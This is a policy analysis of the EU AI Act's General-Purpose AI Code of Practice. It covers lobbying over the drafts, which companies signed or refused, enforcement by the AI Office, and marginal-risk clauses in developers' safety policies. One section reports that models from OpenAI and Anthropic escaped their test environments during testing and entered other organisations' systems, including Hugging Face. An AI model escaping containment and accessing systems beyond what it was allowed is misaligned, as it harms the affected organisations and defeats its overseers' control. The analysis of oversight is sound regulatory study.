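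Microsoft was also inconsistent about recitals. In its February paper, it accused the drafters of confusing recitals with enforceable obligations in the copyright rules, but in its April paper it relied on a recital to defend internal testing. On the other side, CDT relied partly on Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias, to argue that the Code should cover discrimination. Both recitals help show what the legislators meant, but neither settles what Article 55 requires.

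Microsoft also wanted the Code to cover only what a developer can assess in the model itself, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on a model. It used this argument against the entry on manipulation, which it thought depended mostly on how a product used the model. The argument has some merit, because a developer cannot test every product its customers might build. But the Act defines systemic risk partly by its ability to spread along the chain of firms that use a model, so a developer that ignored those uses would miss part of what the law tells it to assess.

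The MEPs thought the third draft fell short of the Act, while the companies thought it went too far. Both could be right because they objected to different provisions. The MEPs had the stronger argument where the draft appeared to make legally relevant risks optional, and the companies had the stronger argument on duties with a weak link to Article 55, such as sharing best practices with competitors.

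### Demands and what happened to them

The table compares demands with the version of the text that followed them. The companies' papers date from February 2025, after the 15 January deadline for comments on the second draft but before the third draft.

| Demand | Who made it, and when | What the next text did |
|---|---|---|
| Take large-scale illegal discrimination off the mandatory list | Google and Microsoft, on the second draft | Granted: the third draft removed it |
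| Replace or loosen prescriptive KPIs | Microsoft, 10 February 2025; Google, 17 February | Granted and exceeded: the third draft removed all KPIs |
| End six-monthly reporting on the Framework | Microsoft, 10 February; Google, 17 February | Granted: annual review in the third draft |
| Limit public reporting to what is necessary | Google, 17 February | Granted: the third draft made publication conditional |
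| Make security rules less prescriptive | Microsoft, 10 February | Mixed: listed measures became examples, but protection against states became firmer |
| Drop compulsory outside assessment | Google, 17 February | Refused: the third draft set detailed rules, with exceptions |
| Narrow outside evaluators' access after release | Microsoft, 10 February | Refused: the third draft required free access for research |
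| Publish companies' risk assessments | CAIDP, on the second draft | Refused: publication became conditional |
| Recognise large-scale rights violations as a systemic risk | CAIDP, on the second draft | Refused: no such entry on the mandatory list |
| Make outside assessment voluntary | Microsoft, 8 April | Mostly refused: the final text kept outside tests, with a narrower task and wider exceptions |
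| Delete the early assessment of each model | Microsoft, 8 April | Granted: the final text has no equivalent |
| Take manipulation off the mandatory list | Microsoft, 8 April | Refused: the final text kept it, with a broader definition in some respects |
| Merge overlapping Commitments | Microsoft, 8 April | Granted: ten safety Commitments instead of 16 |
| Make assessment of fundamental-rights risks compulsory again | MEPs and civil society, March 2025 | Partly granted: a compulsory search for such risks |
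| Pause the AI Act | US government, April; European industries, by July | Refused |

Some of the companies' requests closely match each other or the later text. Google and Microsoft used identical wording when they asked the drafters to downgrade discrimination, which suggests that they had coordinated. Google also wanted transparency duties to be "proportionate, necessary and bound to an explicit objective in the AI Act". The third draft required companies to publish information only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks, both of which are duties under Article 55 of the Act. Microsoft asked the drafters to remove the early assessment and suggested moving its useful parts into the Framework and the Model Report. The final text dropped the assessment but includes a forecast of risk tiers in the Framework.

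However, a company that objects to dozens of provisions will see some of them change even if its objections had no effect. The register lists a 102-page paper that Google sent to the economy ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft were due. A paper that long could match many later changes. The requests that the drafters refused and the changes that companies did not request are therefore better tests of the companies' influence.

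The requirement for outside testing is the most important case in which the Code did not follow company pressure. Google, CCIA and Microsoft all opposed it, but the final text kept it. Microsoft proposed to encourage outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The Code's exceptions for similar models and for companies that search for a qualified assessor without finding one resemble the first and third conditions, but both were already in the third draft before Microsoft wrote. The final text rejects the second condition, so a company with excellent internal testers still needs outside ones.

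The drafters also reversed some of their own concessions. They restored the check on whether companies followed their Framework and added six-monthly updates to some Model Reports, bringing back a kind of paperwork that Microsoft had opposed in February. The Google and Microsoft papers contain no request for the firmer rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk, the longer retention of incident records or the access to chains of thought after release.

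The promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers and the duty to share best practices became weaker, although neither company asked the drafters to drop them in the four papers of February and April. Other companies may have asked for this, or these two may have done so elsewhere, but a weaker provision is not by itself evidence of lobbying.

### Why else might the text have changed?

The Commission wanted companies to sign the Code, which could explain much of what changed in the text. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission did not want to give companies everything, only enough to make them sign. These are critics' opinions, but the incentive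 they describe was real. Haeck described much the same problem more neutrally, reporting that the Commission had to find a text that met its own aims and was still acceptable to the companies and the Trump administration.

The record only partly supports the idea that the drafters changed the text mainly to win signatures. If they had, they should have made the largest concessions on what companies disliked most, and made more of them as the deadline approached. But outside testing survived, and the last round strengthened several rules while weakening others. A negotiator might have offered some of the stronger rules in exchange for the weaker ones. For example, the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk places little burden on a company that sets the limit itself. But the extra updates and the access for evaluators require companies to spend time and money, so it is harder to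 argue that these were added only for appearance.

Companies may also have cared more about concessions on copyright than on safety. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The employers' federation Business Europe called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A company could have accepted a safety rule it disliked because it had won a concession on copyright, and comparing only the safety provisions would not reveal this.

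The limits of the Act could also explain some of the cuts, but not all of them. The chairs spoke of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and some cuts did affect duties that were hard to base on Article 55. For example, publication became conditional, and the duty to share best practices was removed. But if the drafters had applied legal limits consistently, outside testing would have been at risk too. Legal limits also don't explain why the early assessment disappeared, since Article 55 covers risks that arise while a company develops a model.

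The two decisions about the mandatory list are especially hard to reconcile. The drafters removed discrimination partly because it was not clearly specific to the most advanced capabilities. Microsoft made the same argument about manipulation a few weeks later, but the drafters kept manipulation on the list. If the legal test had decided both questions, the drafters would probably have treated the two risks alike or explained why they differed. Lobbying does not explain the difference very well either, because Microsoft asked for both risks to be removed. The drafters may have thought that frontier models added more to the risk of manipulation than to the risk of discrimination.

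Simplification had supporters beyond the technology companies. Bryson, who had no product to defend, criticised the length of the safety section, and the chairs had already presented the third draft as more streamlined. After the Code came out, the German digital association Bitkom (2025) described the final version as simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts. This support for simplification explains the merged Commitments and perhaps the removal of the early assessment, which Microsoft criticised as a duplicate. It does not explain changes that made the text more complicated, such as requiring publication of a document only if and insofar as it is necessary.

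The chairs' own judgement is the most natural explanation for changes that went further than companies had asked, or against what they had asked. Google wanted KPIs that focused on safety without prescribing how to achieve it, and Microsoft wanted them to be "streamlined and outcome oriented". The drafters instead deleted all the KPIs, on the grounds that companies would game them. They may well have believed this, but it was also convenient because they needed to shorten the text.

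The chairs moved the promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers into a list of examples, probably for a reason such as the existing EU directive rather than because they thought the topic unimportant. They would hardly have recommended a new AI Office channel for whistleblowers if they had thought that.

The evidence suggests that companies influenced how often and when they had to report, and how much they had to publish, but had much less success against the main duties. The removal of discrimination is the most consequential change that lobbying may have helped to cause. The drafters had a respectable legal reason for it, but they had also received identical requests from two of the companies whose signatures the Commission wanted. The US letter cannot have caused that change, because it came after the third draft. But US officials had been criticising EU technology rules since at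 least February, so general political pressure began before the letter.

Reactions to the final text are weak evidence of who influenced it. Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports Google's view that the Code had moved closer to Europe's goals since drafting began. The software lobby BSA (2025) welcomed better protection of trade secrets and closer alignment with the Act. But CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) still called the burden on developers disproportionate. A lobby group has reason to keep complaining after a partial success, in case there is another revision, and a company that intends to sign has reason to say that the text improved.

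### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The drafters' notes in the third draft are the best public evidence of their reasoning. But the notes rarely identify who objected to a provision, so readers cannot tell whether an objection came from one company or fifty organisations. The final text has no such notes, which makes the last round of drafting much harder to interpret.

The written submissions would help, especially those from organisations with nothing to gain. Microsoft's request would matter much less if universities and small firms also asked the drafters to delete the early assessment, while the case for the largest developers' influence would be stronger if only they asked for it. A few company papers are public in the German register, but they were written for national politicians and may differ from what the companies told the chairs.

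The minutes of the developers' workshops could show whether the chairs had planned a change before a company requested it, and might show whether any company made its signature depend on a particular provision. Meta's and Google's general warnings about signing are public, but a warning tied to a specific provision, such as the early assessment, would be much stronger evidence.

The drafts that reportedly circulated between March and July would be even more useful. If the early assessment was still in a version that companies received in June but missing from the one published on 10 July, simplification and legal doubts would be less convincing explanations, because the drafters had already had three months to act on them. If the assessment was removed before any company saw a new draft, the access that Nemitz and Oueslati describe could not have caused the removal, but Microsoft's letter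 of 8 April still could have.

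## Who signed, who refused, and what binds those who refused?

Twenty-six companies had signed the whole Code by 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta refused to sign any chapter, and no Chinese developer had signed. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the AI Act, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

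### The decisions of July and August 2025

Mistral was the first leading developer to say it would sign, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Google and Meta still wanted to study the text at that point, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the Code if the AI Board approved the then-current version. This condition would have let OpenAI reconsider if the member states on the Board had insisted on stricter rules.

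Most of OpenAI's announcement is about data centres, schools and start-ups. On safety, OpenAI wrote that the Code reflected principles it already followed. It cited its Preparedness Framework (its policy for releasing advanced models safely), its published reports on major models and its network of outside testers. It complained in general terms that regulation had too often been the focus of attention in Europe and that start-ups needed simpler compliance.

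On 18 July, the day Meta refused to sign, Microsoft's president Brad Smith said his company would probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He said Microsoft wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement. Microsoft later signed, even though the drafters had rejected its April request to make outside testing voluntary.

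Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign the Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic wrote that the Code's compulsory Frameworks built on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. It asked for flexibility because it had revised that policy several times in nearly two years. The latest revision, for example, clarified which attackers one of its security standards was meant to cover.

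Anthropic also thought that developers were still working out how best to assess the systemic risks covered by the Code. It wanted organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, to establish common testing standards. Because the Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a body that shapes common practice could also influence how much the Code demands.

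Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it hoped the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to first-rate AI tools. It warned that the Code could hold back AI in Europe if it departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or forced companies to reveal trade secrets.

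Two of these concerns probably relate to the safety chapter. The AI Office does not approve releases, so Google's complaint about approvals may refer to the time that risk assessments and outside tests add to its own decisions. Google had also argued in February that outside assessors could expose its intellectual property. It therefore seems to have had more reservations about the safety rules than xAI did, but it signed all three chapters.

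xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July, and the Commission published its first list of signatories the next day. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon and IBM among the 26 companies on it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is good evidence that companies were not literally forced. But the Commission certainly put some pressure on them by saying that refusing could mean more requests for information and that signing could reduce a fine.

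### Why did xAI sign only the safety chapter?

Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes xAI as saying that it "supports AI safety" and that part of the Act and the Code promotes it. xAI called the requirements in other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, but it did not criticise any safety rule.

xAI could make this choice because the Code consists of three separately authored chapters that correspond to different duties in the Act. The Transparency and Copyright chapters help a company show compliance with Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter does the same for Article 55. A company can therefore rely on one chapter and prove the rest of its compliance in another way. As the European Commission notes under its list, xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright.

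Companies could sign part of the Code, and xAI accepted ten of its 12 Commitments, including those on outside testing, security and incident reports. If the Code had been all or nothing, xAI would have had to accept copyright rules it disliked or reject safety rules it was willing to follow. If it had refused, outsiders might have blamed the safety rules.

xAI's partial signature is therefore weak evidence that the safety rules were too strict. If anything, it points the other way. A developer that objected only to the safety chapter could have signed the other two and defended its own safety practices under Article 55. No company on the Commission's list did that.

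This evidence is limited. A company that disliked the safety chapter might have preferred to sign the whole code, or to refuse all of it and cite other reasons, because rejecting only that chapter would have looked bad. xAI also judged only the final text, so its signature does not show whether it would have accepted the third draft, which included an early assessment of each new model and a duty to share best practices.

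It is also unclear how much of xAI's decision was about copyright. The company singled out the copyright provisions, but it also declined the Transparency chapter, which offers a form for documenting a model. xAI did not explain in its statement what was wrong with the form. It may have objected to the amount of documentation, or it may just not have wanted to promise more than it had to.

Declining these chapters did not free xAI from the duties behind them, which Article 53 imposes on every developer.

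### What did Meta object to?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He wrote that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

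Kaplan did not say which provisions were uncertain. His objection has some merit, because the Code often uses words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and a signatory that follows every Measure could still be found in breach of the Act. But because Meta refused to sign, it now has to rely on its own reading of Article 55, which is much vaguer than the Code.

Waiting also carried little risk for Meta. The European Commission set no deadline for signing, and signatories may withdraw at any time. The Commission published its guidelines on the Act on the day Meta refused, and the AI Board had not yet finished reviewing the Code. If uncertainty had been the main problem, Meta could have read the guidelines first or signed conditionally, as OpenAI did.

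Meta may have worried more about making specific promises. A company that hasn't signed can argue about what it means to "assess and mitigate" a risk, while a signatory has agreed to search for outside evaluators, produce a Model Report and meet set deadlines, all of which the AI Office can check. This would explain why a large company with many lawyers might prefer the vaguer law, but Kaplan did not make this argument.

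Kaplan's objection that the Code exceeded the Act is equally hard to test, because he named no safety provision. He could have meant outside testing, since Article 55 does not say who must evaluate a model, or the copyright rules, which Google and xAI also criticised.

Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Kaplan's warning that the "over-reach" would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Kaplan may have had the safety chapter in mind, since it is the only one written specifically for frontier models, but the other two chapters also apply to those models. He also said that he shared the concerns of European businesses, whose chief executives had asked for more time to comply, but that request did not concern any safety rule.

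Meta could have signed one or two chapters, as xAI did. Since it rejected all three, it either objected to something in each or opposed the Code as a whole. Kaplan's remark that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" fits the second explanation better. Either way, we can't tell from Meta's refusal whether a weaker rule on outside testing, for example, would have led it to sign.

Meta does not appear to have changed its position since then. It was still missing from the European Commission's list of signatories on 9 September 2026.

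### The Chinese developers

TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies. The list still had none in September 2026, with Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek all absent.

A company's absence from the list is less conclusive than Meta's public refusal, because the Commission names only the signatories that agree to be named. A company could have signed privately, but this is unlikely, since signatories presumably want regulators and customers to know. Whether the Commission can hold these developers to the Act without a signature is more important.

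The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one based in China. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent Chinese companies requests for information, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The Act may be harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Europe. If the company lets people download its model, the AI Office also cannot recall copies they already have. Downloadable models from American and European developers create the same problem, but those developers usually have more business in the EU to lose.

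### How the list changed in its first year

Three companies had joined by April 2026, and one had left. Eight more left between 17 April and 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

| Date of the list | Full signatories | Changes since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Joined: Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa. Left: Re-AuditIA |
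| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Joined: AI Studio Delta. Left: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

xAI appears on all four lists as a signatory of the safety chapter only.

The European Commission does not explain on its signatory page why some firms are no longer listed. The small firms may have withdrawn because enforcement was about to begin. The Commission may have removed firms that neither had nor planned to develop a general-purpose model, since the Code is open only to current and future developers. Some firms may still be signatories but no longer want to be listed.

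The number of full signatories fell by a quarter between April and August 2026, but this made little difference to safety. None of the eight firms that dropped off the list was a leading developer, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models. A firm without such a model can still sign the chapter, but the Commission then expects it to say which of its other models will follow the rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, the seven firms that matter most for systemic risk, all remained on the list.

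Signatories also now have a Signatory Taskforce, a benefit the Commission did not mention on the page in April. The AI Office chairs it, and it is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. Its members can presumably discuss what a word such as "adequate" means in practice before the AI Office judges them by it. Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign, so they probably have no say in those discussions.

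### What binds a company that did not sign?

Meta has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as Google. It has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures satisfy them, while Google can point to the Code. The AI Office can use the same powers against both companies, and Mondaq describes how a case could proceed:

1. The AI Office requests documents or other information under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn the company about possible fines.
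2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. It can require the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. The Commission can fine the company for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act. It can also fine a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation.

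These powers began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. The Commission can put a signatory that breaks the Code through the same four steps, but can fine it only for breaking the Act. A signatory that misses a deadline in the Code might therefore face questions but not necessarily a fine.

Under Article 89, a business that builds on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the Act. This could matter for a developer like Meta that has not signed the safety chapter, because its customers may notice missing documentation or weak safeguards before the regulator does. A complaint could give the AI Office a reason to send a request, though it would not prove a breach.

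The European Commission gives older models an extra year based on their release date, whether or not the developer signed. If Meta released one model in June 2025 and another in March 2026, the AI Office could already act on the second but would have to wait until August 2027 to act on the first. The exception will matter less as companies replace their older models.

Suppose the AI Office asks several developers to say who tested their newest models for cyber risks. A company that signed the whole Code, or just the safety chapter as xAI did, can point to its Model Report, which either identifies the outside evaluators or explains which exception applied. A company that signed nothing might reply that its own staff did all the testing, but it would then have to show that this satisfies Article 55.

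If the AI Office rejected that answer, it could evaluate the model itself and order the company to change its practice. The company could challenge the decision in court, where judges might have to decide whether the Act requires outside testing.

In a November 2026 interview with Portuguese journalists, Virkkunen said the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her claim goes further than the text of Article 55 and contradicts Microsoft's argument that the Act lets developers choose internal tests.

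The interview remark is not a legal ruling, but the Commission has acted in line with it by sending companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work, along with its requests for information. If the AI Office maintains this position, Meta may still have to bring in outside testers, even though it has avoided the Code's detailed rules on outside testing.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A developer that hasn't signed is legally bound by the Act, not by the Code's chapters. But if Mätzler is right, refusing to sign makes less practical difference than the Code's voluntary status suggests.

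### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, to request information from AI developers. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests that week. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

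In one group of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The other group, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not responded to informal questions.

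The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. According to *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said more than 30 companies had received requests but would not name them because the requests were "simple" and talks with all of the companies were continuing. In October, Virkkunen put the number at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. She also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

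It is not public whether Meta or xAI received a request, or which Chinese companies did. In August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. But in November, she said that the request on safety had gone to all the main AI companies and that all of them had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. If that is accurate, Meta was probably among them. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked about the requests in August.

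This secrecy makes it hard to check one of the main promises attached to the Code, the Commission's statement that companies outside it might face more requests than signatories. Checking it would require knowing which companies received requests and what the AI Office asked each of them. The two developers that Virkkunen named had both signed the whole Code, so signing does not prevent questions.

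According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The developers that the Commission asked about safety seem to have avoided both by replying.

### What happened when signatories had incidents?

On 6 November 2026, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests earlier that year, models from both companies had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. In OpenAI's case, these included the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed.

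Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing. This is a serious problem for the Code's reporting rules, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, whether or not they have signed, and the deadline for a report runs from the day a company learns of its model's involvement.

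It is also uncertain whether the Act covers incidents like these. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think the Act does not apply here, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack* on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. However, a Commission official said it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market.

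The Code is clearer on this point, because its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk covers development as well as release. The AI Office can ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether they followed that rule even if the Act's scope is in dispute. Meta never agreed to the Code, so if one of its models escaped from a test, the company could argue that neither the Act nor the Code's wider rule applied. But OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Act did not apply if the Commission tried to fine them.

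Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. The Commission was still gathering information in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

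The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. A signatory's Model Report is likely to give the AI Office more of this information, in a more consistent form, than a non-signatory's own explanation. The AI Office needs staff who can test the models to check whether either is accurate.

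## Can the least careful developer pull the final standard down?

Several safety rules in the Code depend on what other developers do. A careless developer cannot lower the standard for testing merely by testing less. But by releasing a powerful model for anyone to download, it can end another company's duty under the Code to secure weaker models. Its conduct may also give competitors an argument for relaxing their own safeguards, although the AI Office has told signatories they may do so only in exceptional circumstances.

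### Best practice and the state of the art

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, the glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best at a given time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Developers therefore determine best practice among themselves, but universities and government institutes can also advance the state of the art.

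Best practice depends on what developers accept as best, which may differ from what they do. Suppose six developers agree that two weeks of expert testing is the best way to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If one of them cuts its tests to two days to save money but does not dispute that longer tests are better, best practice remains two weeks. It would fall if most of the six came to believe, or at least claim, that two days were enough.

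The glossary does not specify how many developers must accept a method. It also does not limit the group to signatories, so the views of companies that refused to sign may count.

The state of the art is harder to lower, because a better method is still known after companies stop using it. If a university shows that two-week tests miss dangerous abilities that a four-week test would find, the state of the art rises even before any developer adopts the longer test. Once developers accept the longer test as the best one, it becomes best practice, and on a literal reading the state of the art must then be something better still. Developers would be unable to meet that standard if nobody had invented anything better, so the AI Office will have to avoid applying the definition too literally.

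| What happens | Best practice | State of the art |
|---|---|---|
| One developer tests less but still accepts that rivals' methods are better | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Most developers come to accept weaker tests as the best ones | Falls | Largely unchanged, because better methods still exist |
| A university or one developer finds a better method | Unchanged until developers accept it | Rises |
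| Developers generally accept the new method as best | Rises | Has to go beyond the new method |
| Developers stop publishing their methods | Harder for outsiders to identify | Harder to prove, and may advance more slowly |

The Code sets a stricter standard for assessing risks than for reducing them. Companies must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" to evaluate a model, to work out how it could cause harm, and to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. But their safeguards only have to be "appropriate", a term that covers best practice as well as the state of the art. A general decline in care is therefore more likely to weaken companies' safeguards than their risk assessments.

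Even so, companies cannot defend a poor safeguard by showing that everyone uses it. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a filter that users can easily get around would fail however common it was. Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. To enforce these limits, though, the AI Office would have to show that the common safeguard does not work, which is harder than showing that a company has fallen behind its competitors.

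### When an open release removes a security duty

Commitment 6 requires companies to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

Suppose company A has three models with systemic risk and keeps their parameters private. On a broad set of tests, its flagship scores 80, its mid-range model 65 and its small model 50. The best downloadable model scores 45, so A must protect all three. Company B then releases a downloadable model that scores 70. A's mid-range and small models now score lower than a downloadable one, so Commitment 6 no longer applies to them. If company C later releases a downloadable model that scores 85, the flagship becomes exempt too.

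A gets these exemptions without doing anything to earn them, whether or not B signed the Code, assessed its model's risks or gave it any safeguards. The change is hard to reverse because B cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

The Code does not give a reason for the exemption, but the obvious one is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, so protecting the weaker model would cost A money for little benefit. The exemption also helps confine the chapter to the most advanced models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the Code as "very focused on the frontier" and attributes this to a combination of clauses, including the one on "similarly safe or safer" models.

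This reasoning works well for theft if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters. But a model can score lower overall and still be better at designing pathogens. Commitment 6 does not specify whether "inferior" refers to general ability or to each dangerous ability separately, whereas the test for similarly safe models requires companies to compare both. It also does not require a margin for measurement errors. The AI Office could fill these gaps using the recital under which signatories are to interpret every Measure in light of its purpose. The glossary helps a little by making clear that the comparison concerns a single version of a model, so a company cannot exempt a version specially trained for hacking by pointing to the ordinary version's low scores.

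The reasoning is much weaker for tampering. Commitment 6 also covers people who gain access to a model to change it, and its measures include checks for sabotaged training data. If a hacker secretly altered A's mid-range model so that it gave bad advice or inserted flaws into code, A's customers would suffer even though a better model was available elsewhere. The exemption removes these protections along with those against theft.

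In practice, A would probably keep most of its security after B's release, because it would still have to protect the flagship, which may run on the same servers, and any new model more capable than B's. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk and contains no such exemption. But the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply with that article, so A would have a good defence if the AI Office complained that its weaker models were poorly protected.

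### Marginal-risk clauses

The exemption for weaker models is based on the idea that a company need not prevent a harm that others have already made possible. Some developers apply this idea more widely through marginal-risk clauses, which let them relax safeguards when competitors' models already pose comparable risks.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have included some version of this reasoning in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and conclude that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February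 2025 was less specific and said that Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

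OpenAI's clause concerns how much its own model would add to the existing risk, while Anthropic's change concerns what a pause would achieve. If a careful company pauses while its competitors continue, they will develop the dangerous capability anyway, and the careful company may have less money and influence to make it safer. This is a reasonable argument, particularly for a company that is behind. But its competitors can make the same argument, and no company will pause if they all do.

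Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model without safeguards raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by five percentage points. A second company calculates that dropping its own safeguards would add only half a point, because attackers already have the first model. Four more companies reason the same way, so the five together add 2.5 points. If the first company then restores its safeguards, attackers can switch to any of the other models, so each of the six companies can truthfully claim that restoring its own safeguards would make little difference.

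This is the clearest way the least careful developer could pull the standard down. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits the decline, because any company that follows such a rule must keep its safeguards somewhat stronger than those of the company it cites. But a third company without such a promise could cite OpenAI's reduced safeguards and adopt slightly weaker ones.

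### Does the Code allow such clauses?

The safety chapter has no rule on marginal-risk clauses. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. Anthropic's change therefore cannot by itself justify a release under the Code. If a company's own assessment finds the risk unacceptable, it must stop, whether it is ahead of or behind its competitors.

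A company could instead argue that the risk is acceptable because its competitors already pose it. This argument works only if risk "stemming from the model" means the harm that would not otherwise have happened, rather than all the harm that people could do with the model. On that reading, a competitor's carelessness lowers the risk attributed to the company's model. The text gives this reading some support by listing analyses of other models on the market as a source of information for assessing risk. The support is not conclusive, because information about competitors can also show that a risk is growing.

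The company would also have to set out this reasoning in advance, in its Framework. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that companies must therefore decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. This is somewhat too optimistic, because the Code requires only one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, and a company can revise its Framework. But each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed, and the company must give the AI Office the new version. If Anthropic's change carried over into the Framework it submits under the Code, the company had to explain the reasons to the Office.

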